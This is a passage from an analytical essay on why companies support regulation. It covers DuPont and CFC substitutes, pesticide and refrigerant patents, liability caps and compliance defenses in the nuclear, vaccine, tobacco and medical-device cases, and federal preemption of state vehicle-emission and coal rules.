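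DuPont presented the decision as based on science. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that the company's policy had evolved with the best available scientific information, and gave the turn of the century as the target. Another executive testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but management had already decided in 1986 that the business's future was in substitutes. DuPont also had fairly little to lose. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins. DuPont's vice president for external affairs argued internally that other producers would soon withdraw from CFCs, so DuPont should announce first and get most of the public credit.

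In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. The European Community had proposed 1997, a date DuPont doubted it could meet. But in 1991 DuPont executives took new findings about Arctic ozone to the head of the EPA and encouraged the agency to bring the deadline forward. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. By then DuPont had HFC products to sell. It had planned to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement in car air conditioners, at the end of 1990. DuPont intended to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million American cars still needed them.

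### The story about expiring patents

According to a popular account, DuPont turned against CFCs because its patent on Freon was about to expire and cheap competitors were about to enter the market. People who make this claim often also deny that CFCs harm ozone, as in the reader's letter *Ozone ‘depletion’ a DuPont manipulation* (The Nation, 2018).

The CFC patents expired too early to explain DuPont's change of position. General Motors patented the CFC family within about a year of identifying it as a source of refrigerants in 1928, according to Andersen and colleagues. The reference publisher Salem Press records a further US patent to General Motors in 1935. American patents then lasted seventeen years from grant, so even the 1935 patent expired in 1952, more than thirty years before DuPont changed its position. By the 1970s several other companies were selling the same chemicals. DuPont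 officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced the decision, but the dates are much better evidence, since one would expect the officials to say this in any case.

Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, made a more careful claim in 1990. He said the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the treaty gave companies a chance to sell new, more profitable compounds. This fits the record much better. But patents had not protected CFCs for decades, which helps to explain why CFCs were a low-margin business but not why DuPont acted in 1986.

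### Whether DuPont already had a substitute

Sources also disagree about how far DuPont had developed substitutes before the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes made the treaty possible. It says DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives immediately before and after the treaty.

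Parson replies that the important advances came after governments had decided on a 50 percent cut, and that the threat of regulation prompted them. Any competent chemist could list candidate substitutes in 1974, but even after learning to make one in a laboratory, companies still had to test its toxicity, ensure that it worked with existing lubricants and seals, and work out how to produce it by the ton. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell co-wrote that paper, but the 1997 article with Briscoe makes a weaker claim, crediting DuPont with only "limited" progress on substitutes and describing the breakthrough as something European producers feared.

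Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, used patent data to test whether companies had been hiding finished CFC substitutes before the treaty. She counted the American patents that mentioned any of 14 molecules that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals that had similar applications but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and flat until 1987. They then rose to about five times their earlier level relative to the comparison group, although a different statistical method gave a smaller increase of about 135 percent. Companies with hidden inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, but Dugoua found a gradual rise with no initial spike. Her counts cover the whole industry, so DuPont could still have held back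 a few inventions. But DuPont's known filings also came late. According to a company profile, *DuPont Scientist Works to Develop Safer Refrigerants*, its researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989.

DuPont could have the replacement motive before it had a finished product, as long as it believed that it would do better than its competitors at developing one. That belief was reasonable because DuPont had the largest CFC business, a large research budget and several years of earlier work to build on.

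### Science, regulation and profit

The threat of regulation probably did most to end DuPont's defense of CFCs, and the prospect of selling substitutes then gave it a reason to speed up the phase-out. The best evidence is what the company did in 1980. By then CFCs were a poor business, chemists had identified the substitutes, and the EPA was proposing the kind of ban that would have created a market for them. DuPont still organized against the proposal, and gave up its substitutes research once the threat of regulation passed, which suggests that profit from substitutes was not enough to win its support. An important difference from the later phase-out is that the 1980 proposal covered only the United States, so DuPont might have lost sales to European producers that could go on making CFCs.

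European companies' behavior supports the same conclusion. ICI and Atochem could also expect to profit from substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that the two companies' long-term interests were the same as DuPont's. But they faced no comparable threat at home and still had their aerosol sales. They accepted limits reluctantly, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

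Scientific findings clearly affected the timing. The Ozone Trends Panel's report came out between Heckert's letter of March 4, 1988 and the announcement of March 24, while the economics of CFCs stayed the same. The company also had a public promise to keep, and two of its own scientists recommended the change. But the report also made stricter regulation more likely, and DuPont's managers knew it, so they had reason to act that month whether they were worried about ozone or about Congress. Falkner points out that the report did not dictate any particular policy, and that DuPont could have gone on defending the 50 percent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs did.

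Profit explains more of what DuPont did after 1988. Its views on how urgently governments should act tended to match what it had to sell. It pressed for an earlier end to CFCs but fought limits on HCFCs, which also destroy ozone, though much less of it. Its argument for HCFCs was serious. HCFC-123, for example, does less than 2 percent of the damage of the CFC that refrigerators used, and without such chemicals many users might have kept their CFC equipment longer. But DuPont also planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

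### How the plan partly misfired

Many customers did not buy the replacements. Electronics companies used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards, and this was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T helped develop a cleaning agent made from a natural product, and other companies found ways to make circuit boards that did not need cleaning. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while chemical companies were still searching for a substitute. An environmental manager at one electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that CFCs would end sooner or later and the company preferred to move at its own pace.

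European makers of spray cans turned to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper than HCFCs. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator manufacturer to try hydrocarbons as a coolant, and within a few years the technology had 90 percent of the household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs and related compounds.

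Congress also took some of the gains. A shrinking supply of CFCs would raise their price, and the producers still allowed to make them would profit. Congress adopted a windfall profits tax on the chemicals at the urging of environmental groups. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments also limited HCFCs and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. The treaty's parties added HCFCs to the phase-out in 1992, although DuPont and Atochem lobbied successfully for late deadlines.

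DuPont and the other large producers kept most of the market for coolants in large commercial refrigeration, and carmakers adopted HFC-134a. Historians disagree about how well the producers did overall. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty brought DuPont substantial benefits. Falkner regards it as a second-best outcome for companies that had fought regulation for over ten years and then had to pay for the conversion. Both can be right, because DuPont may have done better than a producer that resisted to the end, but worse than it would have if nobody had ever suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

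### Pesticides and HFCs

Pesticide makers have shown the same motive, sometimes more clearly. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and been the only company to sell. The political scientist Rebecca Perlman describes the case in a summary of *For Safety or Profit?* and argues that such requests are common. When a pesticide's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies. A ban removes both the original and the copies from the market, so farmers have to buy something newer, which the original company may still have under patent.

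Perlman studied changes between 1996 and 2015 in American limits on pesticide residue in food. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. The adjustment for safety matters because older pesticides may well be more dangerous, which would be a good reason to restrict them first. No such adjustment is perfect, but farm groups also petition the EPA about residue limits, and they were no more likely to ask for stricter ones when a pesticide was out of patent.

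A pesticide company can get its own old product taken off the market without criticizing it. Regulators depend on manufacturers for much of what they know about a chemical's risks, so if the law requires periodic proof that an old pesticide is safe, the company can decline to supply the data. Perlman found in congressional testimony that the more innovative companies had lobbied for rules that made it easier to remove old products systematically in this way.

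The refrigerant industry later went through a second replacement. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut their use. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which directed the EPA to reduce the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent over fifteen years. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, supported the law, as did its competitor Honeywell. Both companies were already selling HFOs, a newer family of coolants that warm the climate far less. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy also supported the law. DuPont had helped found this lobbying group in 1980, under another name, to resist limits on CFCs.

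Patents are a more plausible part of the explanation this time. C2ES (2016), a climate policy organization, noted that there were many patents on alternatives to HFCs and that some of these patents still had years to run. Unlike DuPont in 1986, the producers also had a finished product to sell before Congress acted. But several states had begun to restrict HFCs, so the companies could not count on an unregulated market if the federal bill failed.

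## Accepting rules in order to limit liability

A rule can also be worth its cost if it reduces what a company expects to pay in court. In the United States, people usually sue over harmful products and industrial accidents under state tort law, which covers wrongful injuries. One faulty product can lead to thousands of suits.

Legislators can limit a company's liability by capping the total it must pay, giving it a legal defense if it followed the official safety rules, sending injured people to a compensation fund instead of a court, or passing a federal law that blocks claims under state law.

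### When a certain cost is the better choice

Suppose again that a heater company would spend $10 million a year to fit a shut-off valve. This time, the law that requires the valve also bars gas-leak lawsuits against companies that fit it. Without the law, the company's lawyers estimate a 1 percent chance each year of judgments totaling $1.5 billion, an expected cost of $15 million a year. The company gains $5 million a year by supporting the law, and would break even if the yearly chance of those judgments were one in 150.

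If the chance is only half a percent, the expected cost falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the valve costs. The company may still want the law, because judgments of $1.5 billion could bankrupt it and lenders charge more when they see that risk. Companies regularly pay insurers more than their expected losses to avoid such risks. If the company would pay $12 million a year to insure against the judgments, it should be willing to pay $10 million for the valve. If no insurer will cover it, changing the law may be the only way to remove the risk.

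A start-up with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million, so if the same judgments have a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, their expected annual cost to its owners is only $50,000. A dominant firm with other profitable businesses has far more to lose, so it can have a reason to seek limits on liability even when the limits protect its competitors too.

### A cap: the Price-Anderson Act

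In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors. The lawyer Harold Green helped draft the law at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that both promoted and regulated the industry. In *Nuclear Power*, Green (1973) recalled a tacit understanding that nobody would dwell on liability while the bill was pending, because doing so might frighten the public. Industry executives met to discuss liability within weeks of the law's enactment.

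Insurers had no experience with reactors, but they eventually offered about $60 million of cover per plant, four times what any American industrial plant had previously been able to buy. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, although it relied on extreme assumptions. A vice president of Westinghouse, one of the two main reactor makers, told Congress that the company could not risk its financial stability "for a relatively small project". General Electric, the other, said it would leave the business unless Congress acted. The chairman of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, would not risk his company's solvency either.

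Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The operator of a large nuclear plant had to buy all the private insurance available, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million in further damages. Nobody was liable for damages above that total. A congressional staff director had suggested the $500 million figure, without any technical basis, as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. The protection covered anyone who might be at fault, including the reactor's designers, its parts suppliers, and an airline whose plane crashed into the plant.

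The basic structure survives, but reactor owners have taken over the government's share. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per plant | $500 million per site |
| Next layer | $500 million from the government | About $15 billion from the owners of all 95 covered reactors |
| Surcharge on those owners | None | Up to about $750 million |
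| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident caused $2.5 billion in damage, the plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would pay the other $2 billion, about $21 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. The most they could owe is $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with the surcharge, and they would pay it in annual installments. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for any damage above the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

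Congress created the shared layer in 1975. By 1982 there were enough reactors for it to replace the government's promise at large plants, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). The industry had also made a concession in 1966, when Congress provided for reactor companies to waive most of their legal defenses after a serious release of radiation. Victims would still have to prove that the accident had harmed them, but not that anyone had been careless.

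General Electric raised the insurance problem in the 1954 hearings, so the industry was clearly seeking protection and not just accepting it. It is harder to know whether private companies would have refused to build reactors without it. Green points out that many of the same companies did dangerous work for the government with no comparable protection. He thought they would eagerly have sold the same reactors to the Atomic Energy Commission, although its sites were more remote. The companies also had a strong bargaining position, because many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build its own power reactors, and the Eisenhower administration, which opposed this, needed private companies to go ahead. Consolidated Edison of New York said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. A year later it said it would build the reactor but not load the fuel until someone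 solved the problem.

### A defense for companies that complied

In most American states, a company can cite its compliance with safety regulations as evidence that it took care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. A compliance defense takes that decision away from the jury. Michigan adopted a strong version for medicines in 1995. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a drug and the company sold it with the approved label, an injured patient could not win a product liability suit unless the company had bribed the agency or misled it about the drug. People who said diet drugs had injured them challenged the law, but the Michigan Supreme Court upheld it in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). The state legislature repealed it in 2023.

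With such a defense, a regulator's approval gives the company legal protection as well as permission to sell. The company may then prefer a regulator with real authority to none, as long as it can meet the standard. How much the public gets in return depends on how demanding that standard is. This matters for proposals such as Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that would give AI developers this kind of defense.

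### A compensation scheme: childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, many parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, believing it had caused brain damage in their children. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

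Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Ruling Shields Vaccine Makers from Suits* (2011) says the act aimed to protect the vaccine supply by shielding companies from most lawsuits. A family must first bring its claim to a federal program known as the vaccine court, with the government as the defendant. The family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes the vaccine caused it.

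A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. By early 2011 the program had awarded more than $1.8 billion in nearly 2,500 cases, and it was still taking claims in 2026. The tax replaces an unpredictable liability with a fixed cost per dose, which manufacturers can add to the price. But the tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so a company saves no tax by making its vaccine safer than a competitor's.

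Families who reject the vaccine court's decision can sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds. The key provision, quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011), is a compliance defense that protects a manufacturer from damages for "unavoidable" side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper directions and warnings.

The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who had a seizure disorder and developmental delays, argued that the manufacturer could have avoided her injuries by using a safer vaccine design. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2. According to *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*, by the Congressional Research Service, the Court held that the act bars all claims that a defective design caused a vaccine's side effects. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved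 their designs as science advanced.

### Blocked claims: cigarettes

Federal law can also block state damages claims without providing a substitute. After the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission moved to require health warnings on cigarette packages and in advertisements. Congress instead passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in 1965, which required each package to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act also prohibited states from requiring any other health statement on the package and delayed the commission's plan to require warnings in advertisements until 1969.

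The label could help cigarette companies in court even when the act did not block a suit, because smokers who had bought labeled packages for years would find it harder to persuade a jury that nobody had warned them.

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued the cigarette maker Liggett and two other companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the 1965 act prevented legislators and regulators from requiring different warnings but did not block damages claims. But in 1969 Congress had replaced the relevant clause with a broader one that barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising for reasons of smoking and health. Most of the justices agreed that a damages award can amount to a requirement, because a company must change its conduct to avoid paying again. The later clause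 therefore blocked claims that companies should have included stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969, but not claims that they had lied about the dangers, conspired to hide them or broken an express promise to customers.

### Blocked claims: devices, drugs and pesticides

Later disputes have depended on similar wording. Vladeck (2008), in *The Emerging Threat of Regulatory Preemption*, describes how Congress came to regulate medical devices in 1976 after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many users. The law barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, but nobody suggested in the deliberations that injured patients should lose their right to sue. Writing in January 2008, Vladeck expected the Supreme Court to allow suits over devices that the FDA had specifically approved.

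A month later the Court ruled 8 to 1 the other way in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A balloon catheter had burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter's design and label after its most thorough kind of review, and the Court held that a jury could not in effect demand a different design or label. Patients could still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules.

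In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a similar claim succeed against a drug company. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery and caused gangrene. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method used. A jury found the warning inadequate, and the Court upheld the verdict 6 to 3. Congress had not expressly barred damages claims over prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the label without first getting the FDA's permission. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 statement that its approval of a label should block most such suits.

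New drugs also go through a demanding review, so the two companies' different outcomes had more to do with the wording of the statutes than with how closely the FDA had checked the products. A company that expects regulation therefore has good reason to lobby over this clause, even if it doesn't object to the safety requirements. In the earlier *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let patients sue over devices that reached the market through a quicker route for products similar to older ones. The maker of a risky device may prefer the longer, stricter review, despite the added expense, if approval blocks most lawsuits.

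The Supreme Court extended this protection to pesticide labels in *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026). It overturned a $1.25 million verdict over the weedkiller Roundup (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026). The EPA had approved labels with no cancer warning, and the Court held 7 to 2 that state law could not require the manufacturer to add one. According to the law firm Dechert, the decision relies on *Riegel*, and its reasoning may extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

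The *Riegel* decision is weak evidence of what device makers wanted in 1976, because it came more than thirty years later and few could have counted on it. The evidence about mattress makers is more direct but still ambiguous. When several states began to consider their own fire standards for mattresses, the industry's trade association asked the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission for a single national standard. In its 2006 rule, the commission said the standard would override conflicting state tort law, according to Daily Report for Executives' *Agencies Move to Override State Law As Part of Federal Rulemaking Process* (2006). But the association had asked for uniformity, which does not establish that it was also worried about lawsuits.

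### The case for limiting liability

Supporters of liability limits argue that some activities are useful to society but carry risks that no company can insure on its own. The last American maker of DTP nearly left the vaccine market, although children still needed the vaccine. Private insurers can help cover such risks only if they know the most they could lose, and a cap on liability sets that amount.

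A cap can even help victims if it comes with compulsory insurance, because unlimited liability does little for them when the company responsible has no money. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, insurers immediately advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

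The argument for blocking claims is mainly about expertise. In *Riegel*, the Court's majority reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA has to weigh both. Different juries could also demand different designs or warnings for the same product.

### The case against

Critics reply that liability gives companies a reason to take care. Insurers charge more to cover a dangerous plant, and a company may decide not to build the plant if the danger is great enough. Green argued that the Price-Anderson Act removed this check for the largest accidents. Operators paid the government a fee for its promise to cover them, but the fee did not reflect how risky their plants were.

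The size of the benefit to nuclear companies is uncertain because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the off-site costs of the most severe accidents at American plants, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. In a $57 billion accident, about $40 billion would fall above the cap. If the chance of such an accident at a reactor were one in a million each year, the cap would save the industry an expected $40,000 a year per reactor. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected saving would be $4 million, well above the $1.1 million that the operator of a single-reactor site pays on average for its private insurance.

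Even with the cap, reactor owners have strong reasons to avoid accidents. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for liability claims and legal expenses. Vaccine manufacturers and companies with approved devices also risk losing sales if their products prove harmful, but they may never have to compensate the people they injure for much of the harm.

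Official standards can also be out of date. More than 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank, although the ship complied with British rules on lifeboats. Vladeck notes that those rules dated from when the largest ship afloat was a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size. A company that can avoid liability by following an outdated rule has less reason to go beyond it.

Lawsuits also uncover evidence that regulators miss. Drug trials usually involve a few thousand patients at most and last about a year, so they can fail to detect rare or delayed side effects. Vladeck reports that in the mid-2000s the FDA had only about 100 professional staff to monitor some 3,000 prescription drugs on the market for such problems. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can make the company hand over internal documents. A lawyer suing the maker of the antidepressant Paxil told *Daily Report for Executives* in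 2006 that this had produced "mounds and mounds" of documents the FDA had never seen. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission made a similar point when objecting to the claim that the mattress rule overrode tort law.

A cap preserves more of this evidence than the alternatives, because injured people can still sue and demand documents. The administrators of a compensation fund that pays regardless of fault have little reason to investigate what the manufacturer knew. If federal law blocks a claim, a judge may dismiss the suit before the company has to produce any documents.

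## Heading off stricter rules through federal preemption

A federal law can block state regulations as well as state lawsuits. A firm that has opposed all regulation of its product may therefore ask Congress for a federal rule once states begin to act. The benefit to the firm depends on how much freedom the law leaves the states.

### Floors and ceilings

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) explains that Congress can displace state law expressly, by writing preemption into a statute, or implicitly, through the way the statute works. In either case, the federal law may set a minimum standard (a floor), a maximum (a ceiling), or both. According to ChangeLab Solutions, the Clean Water Act sets a floor because it overrides weaker state pollution standards but allows stronger ones. A ceiling may leave states free to set weaker rules. If federal law takes over a subject completely, it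 is both a floor and a ceiling.

Federal floors are fairly easy to justify, since a weak state rule would otherwise undermine the federal one. In *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, Glicksman and Levy (2007) are more doubtful about ceilings, because a stricter state rule does not interfere with enforcing the federal standard and seems to serve the same environmental purpose. They accept that Congress also wants to limit the burden on industry, but question whether that justifies stopping states from doing more.

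### When to ask Congress for a rule

Suppose several states are considering safety rules for gas heaters that together would cost the heater company $40 million a year. Its managers think there is a 60 percent chance that the rules will pass, so the expected cost is $24 million a year. A bill in Congress would set a national standard that costs the company $15 million a year and would forbid states to go beyond it. The bill would save the company an expected $9 million a year, so the company should seek it.

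If the chance of state rules falls to 30 percent, their expected cost is $12 million and the company should oppose the same bill. The break-even point is 37.5 percent. Before any state has shown interest, the chance is close to zero, which is why a firm can oppose every proposal for years and then ask Congress for a law once that chance rises.

The company supports this bill only because the national standard is a ceiling, which prevents states from adopting stricter rules. If the standard were just a floor, the company would face a 60 percent chance of paying $40 million and a 40 percent chance of paying $15 million. Its expected cost would be $30 million, compared with $24 million under no federal law, so it should oppose a bill that sets only a floor.

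Legislators might also remove the ceiling from the company's bill before passing it. If the managers see a 20 percent chance of this, the expected cost of going to Congress rises from $15 million to $18 million, which is still worth paying. If the chance is above 60 percent, the company would do better not to go.

### Uniformity and leniency

A federal ceiling can save a firm money in two ways, by replacing many rules with one and by making that one rule weaker. Suppose no single heater satisfies every state's rules, so the company would have to design, test and stock several models, and complying would cost it $40 million a year. A national standard as strict as the strictest state's would cost it $28 million a year, because it could sell one model everywhere. The $12 million saved is the value of uniformity. Weakening the standard until it costs $15 million a year would save another $13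 million, which is the value of leniency.

At a 60 percent chance of state rules, the company would reject the strict national standard, because the standard would cost $28 million and the expected cost of state rules is $24 million. At 80 percent, the expected cost of state rules rises to $32 million, so the company would accept the strict standard. An industry should therefore offer Congress more as state rules become more likely.

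In public, companies nearly always ask for uniform rules rather than weaker ones, because uniformity is the more respectable request. But when state rules differ only in strictness, a firm can get uniformity without Congress by building everything to the strictest state's standard. If it lobbies for a weaker federal ceiling instead, it wants leniency too.

### How state laws create demand for federal ones

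The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian applied this reasoning to American air pollution law in 1985, disputing the belief that federal environmental statutes came from a well-intentioned Congress. According to the summary of their argument in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007), the first significant federal air pollution laws were partly the work of carmakers and producers of soft coal, a cheap, smoky fuel. Both industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules, and they sought a uniform federal standard to override them.

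DeShazo and Freeman call this defensive preemption, and add that state laws can also lead environmental groups to seek federal legislation. A state rule on greenhouse gases does little about a global problem, so the groups that won it ask for a national one. State officials may also want other states to share the cost. Congress is more likely to act when industry and its opponents both want a federal law, even if they want different ones.

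Writing about climate policy, they expected Congress to adopt a national system of tradable emission permits soon. Industry and environmental groups backed the Waxman-Markey bill, but the Senate never voted on it. State action can explain why both sides want a federal law, but it doesn't ensure that they can agree on one or find enough votes to pass it.

### Vehicle emissions, 1965 to 1967

A 1959 California law required the state's health department to set air quality standards and determine the necessary vehicle controls. California issued the country's first vehicle emission standards during the 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). According to a reference article from EBSCO, carmakers opposed any program that might raise costs or reduce sales, and called for more research.

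In 1965 Congress authorized national emission standards for new cars. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) finds that Congress relied mainly on testimony about the trouble that differing state standards would cause manufacturers. The witness, James Quigley, was an official at the federal health department who was imagining what he would want if he made cars, so his testimony is weak evidence of what carmakers wanted that year.

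The evidence from 1967 is better. By then several other states were preparing to follow California, and the manufacturers told Congress that they needed a single national standard to avoid undue economic strain. The health department asked Congress to preempt state standards explicitly, and Congress did so. The industry made its request after states had acted and before Congress preempted them, as Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's account requires.

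The industry got only part of what it wanted. Carmakers had objected to separate treatment for California, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. Stanford's *California's Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues 50-Year Struggle* describes how their allies in Congress tried and failed to end it in 1967. Senator George Murphy of California proposed a waiver instead. The federal government would have to let a state set stricter standards if the state had adopted its own before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The Senate committee reasoned that a company facing "only one potential variation" could keep its costs down.

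Protection rose in most of the country because most states had no standards of their own. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions law, notes that California's regulations became the basis of the federal ones. People in states that would have set stricter standards lost out. In 1977 a House committee concluded that the ceiling "prevents effective protection of public health" in places that could not meet federal air quality goals without cleaner cars.

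Congress responded that year by allowing other states to adopt California's standards, as long as they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. In 1990 it barred states from any action that would force companies to build a "third vehicle" different from both the federal and the Californian one. Carmakers kept most of the uniformity they had asked for in 1967 but lost much of the protection against stricter rules. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars.

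### What carmakers did when California went further

In 2004 California adopted limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers sued, arguing that federal fuel economy law preempted the limits. The EPA then refused California a waiver, the only outright refusal among more than 100 requests since 1967. Legal Planet's *The Car Industry's Rollback Effort* (2017) cites a *New York Times* report that the refusal was part of a deal in which the industry supported an energy bill. The carmakers dropped their opposition in 2009, when they needed a federal bailout.

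Ten years later the Trump administration moved to take away California's authority, and the industry split. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet a slightly relaxed version of the state's standard nationwide. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. According to the Stanford publication & the West, carmakers do not design different vehicles for different states, so California's rules had already become the national standard in practice. The four companies chose to get uniformity by following the stricter rule, while the others were trying to preserve the chance of a weaker one.

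In 2025 Congress voted to overturn three of California's waivers, including one for rules that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in 2035. President Trump signed the resolutions in June. The carmakers' main trade association had urged Congress to pass them. Most of its members sold cars under both the federal and California rules and could have built to California's, so the association mainly wanted looser rules. But it also argued that too few customers would buy the electric cars California required.

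A federal ceiling also lasts only as long as the law or rule that creates it. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the 2009 finding behind its greenhouse gas standards. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* treats the decision as the start of a wider dismantling of federal greenhouse gas regulation. When a federal agency stops regulating something, states and plaintiffs can argue that no federal rule remains to displace state rules or lawsuits.

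### Coal, and a rival explanation

The coal industry followed a similar course. In 1965 New York City ordered sulfur pollution reduced over five years, and the next year four northeastern states announced a joint plan to deal with smoke and gases from coal. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, reports that these threats led the industry, especially the companies that burned coal, to reconsider its opposition to federal regulation. A manager at National Steel complained to Congress that people were "playing a numbers game" with state standards by setting them ever lower.

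But Johnston attributes most federal environmental law to demand from older industrial states, rather than to industry's search for a ceiling. By the late 1960s, these states' residents were rich enough to want cleaner air, and their cities had already cut coal smoke greatly. The states worried that further controls would drive factories to the South and West, where land and labor were cheap, the air was clean, and new interstate highways made it easy to ship goods. A federal minimum would make relocation less attractive by raising costs in the South and West too.

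Johnston uses a simple voting model to show how such a minimum can win a majority. Voters in three states of equal size want to cut pollution by 20, 50 and 80 percent respectively, and they all vote on a national minimum. Voters in the 80 percent state lose nothing from a lower minimum, because they can exceed it. They can therefore join voters in the 50 percent state to outvote the 20 percent state, and the minimum settles at about 50 percent. Only the 20 percent state has to change what it does, although a minority there who wanted cleaner air will be pleased.

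The best evidence for this account is the Prevention of Significant Deterioration program, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. It restricted new pollution in places where the air was cleaner than federal standards required. The program offered these places little health benefit and made it harder for them to attract factories. National associations of cities and mayors supported it, and told the Supreme Court that it would prevent "economic coercion between competing regions". In 1965, New York's mayor had backed a federal bill on vehicle exhaust and complained that neighboring municipalities undercut the city's efforts, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Air Pollution Solid Waste*.

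Industry fought the 1977 program hard. Eight large oil companies sued to stop an earlier version, and the head of the National Coal Association said it had done the coal and electric industries more harm than any other reading of the law. This opposition supports Johnston's claim that the program did not originate as a favor to business. It is harder to reconcile with another part of the theory, that companies in the older states joined their neighbors in supporting federal minimums. Johnston's own history shows that mayors and legislators from those states were in favor but that industry was largely united in opposition.

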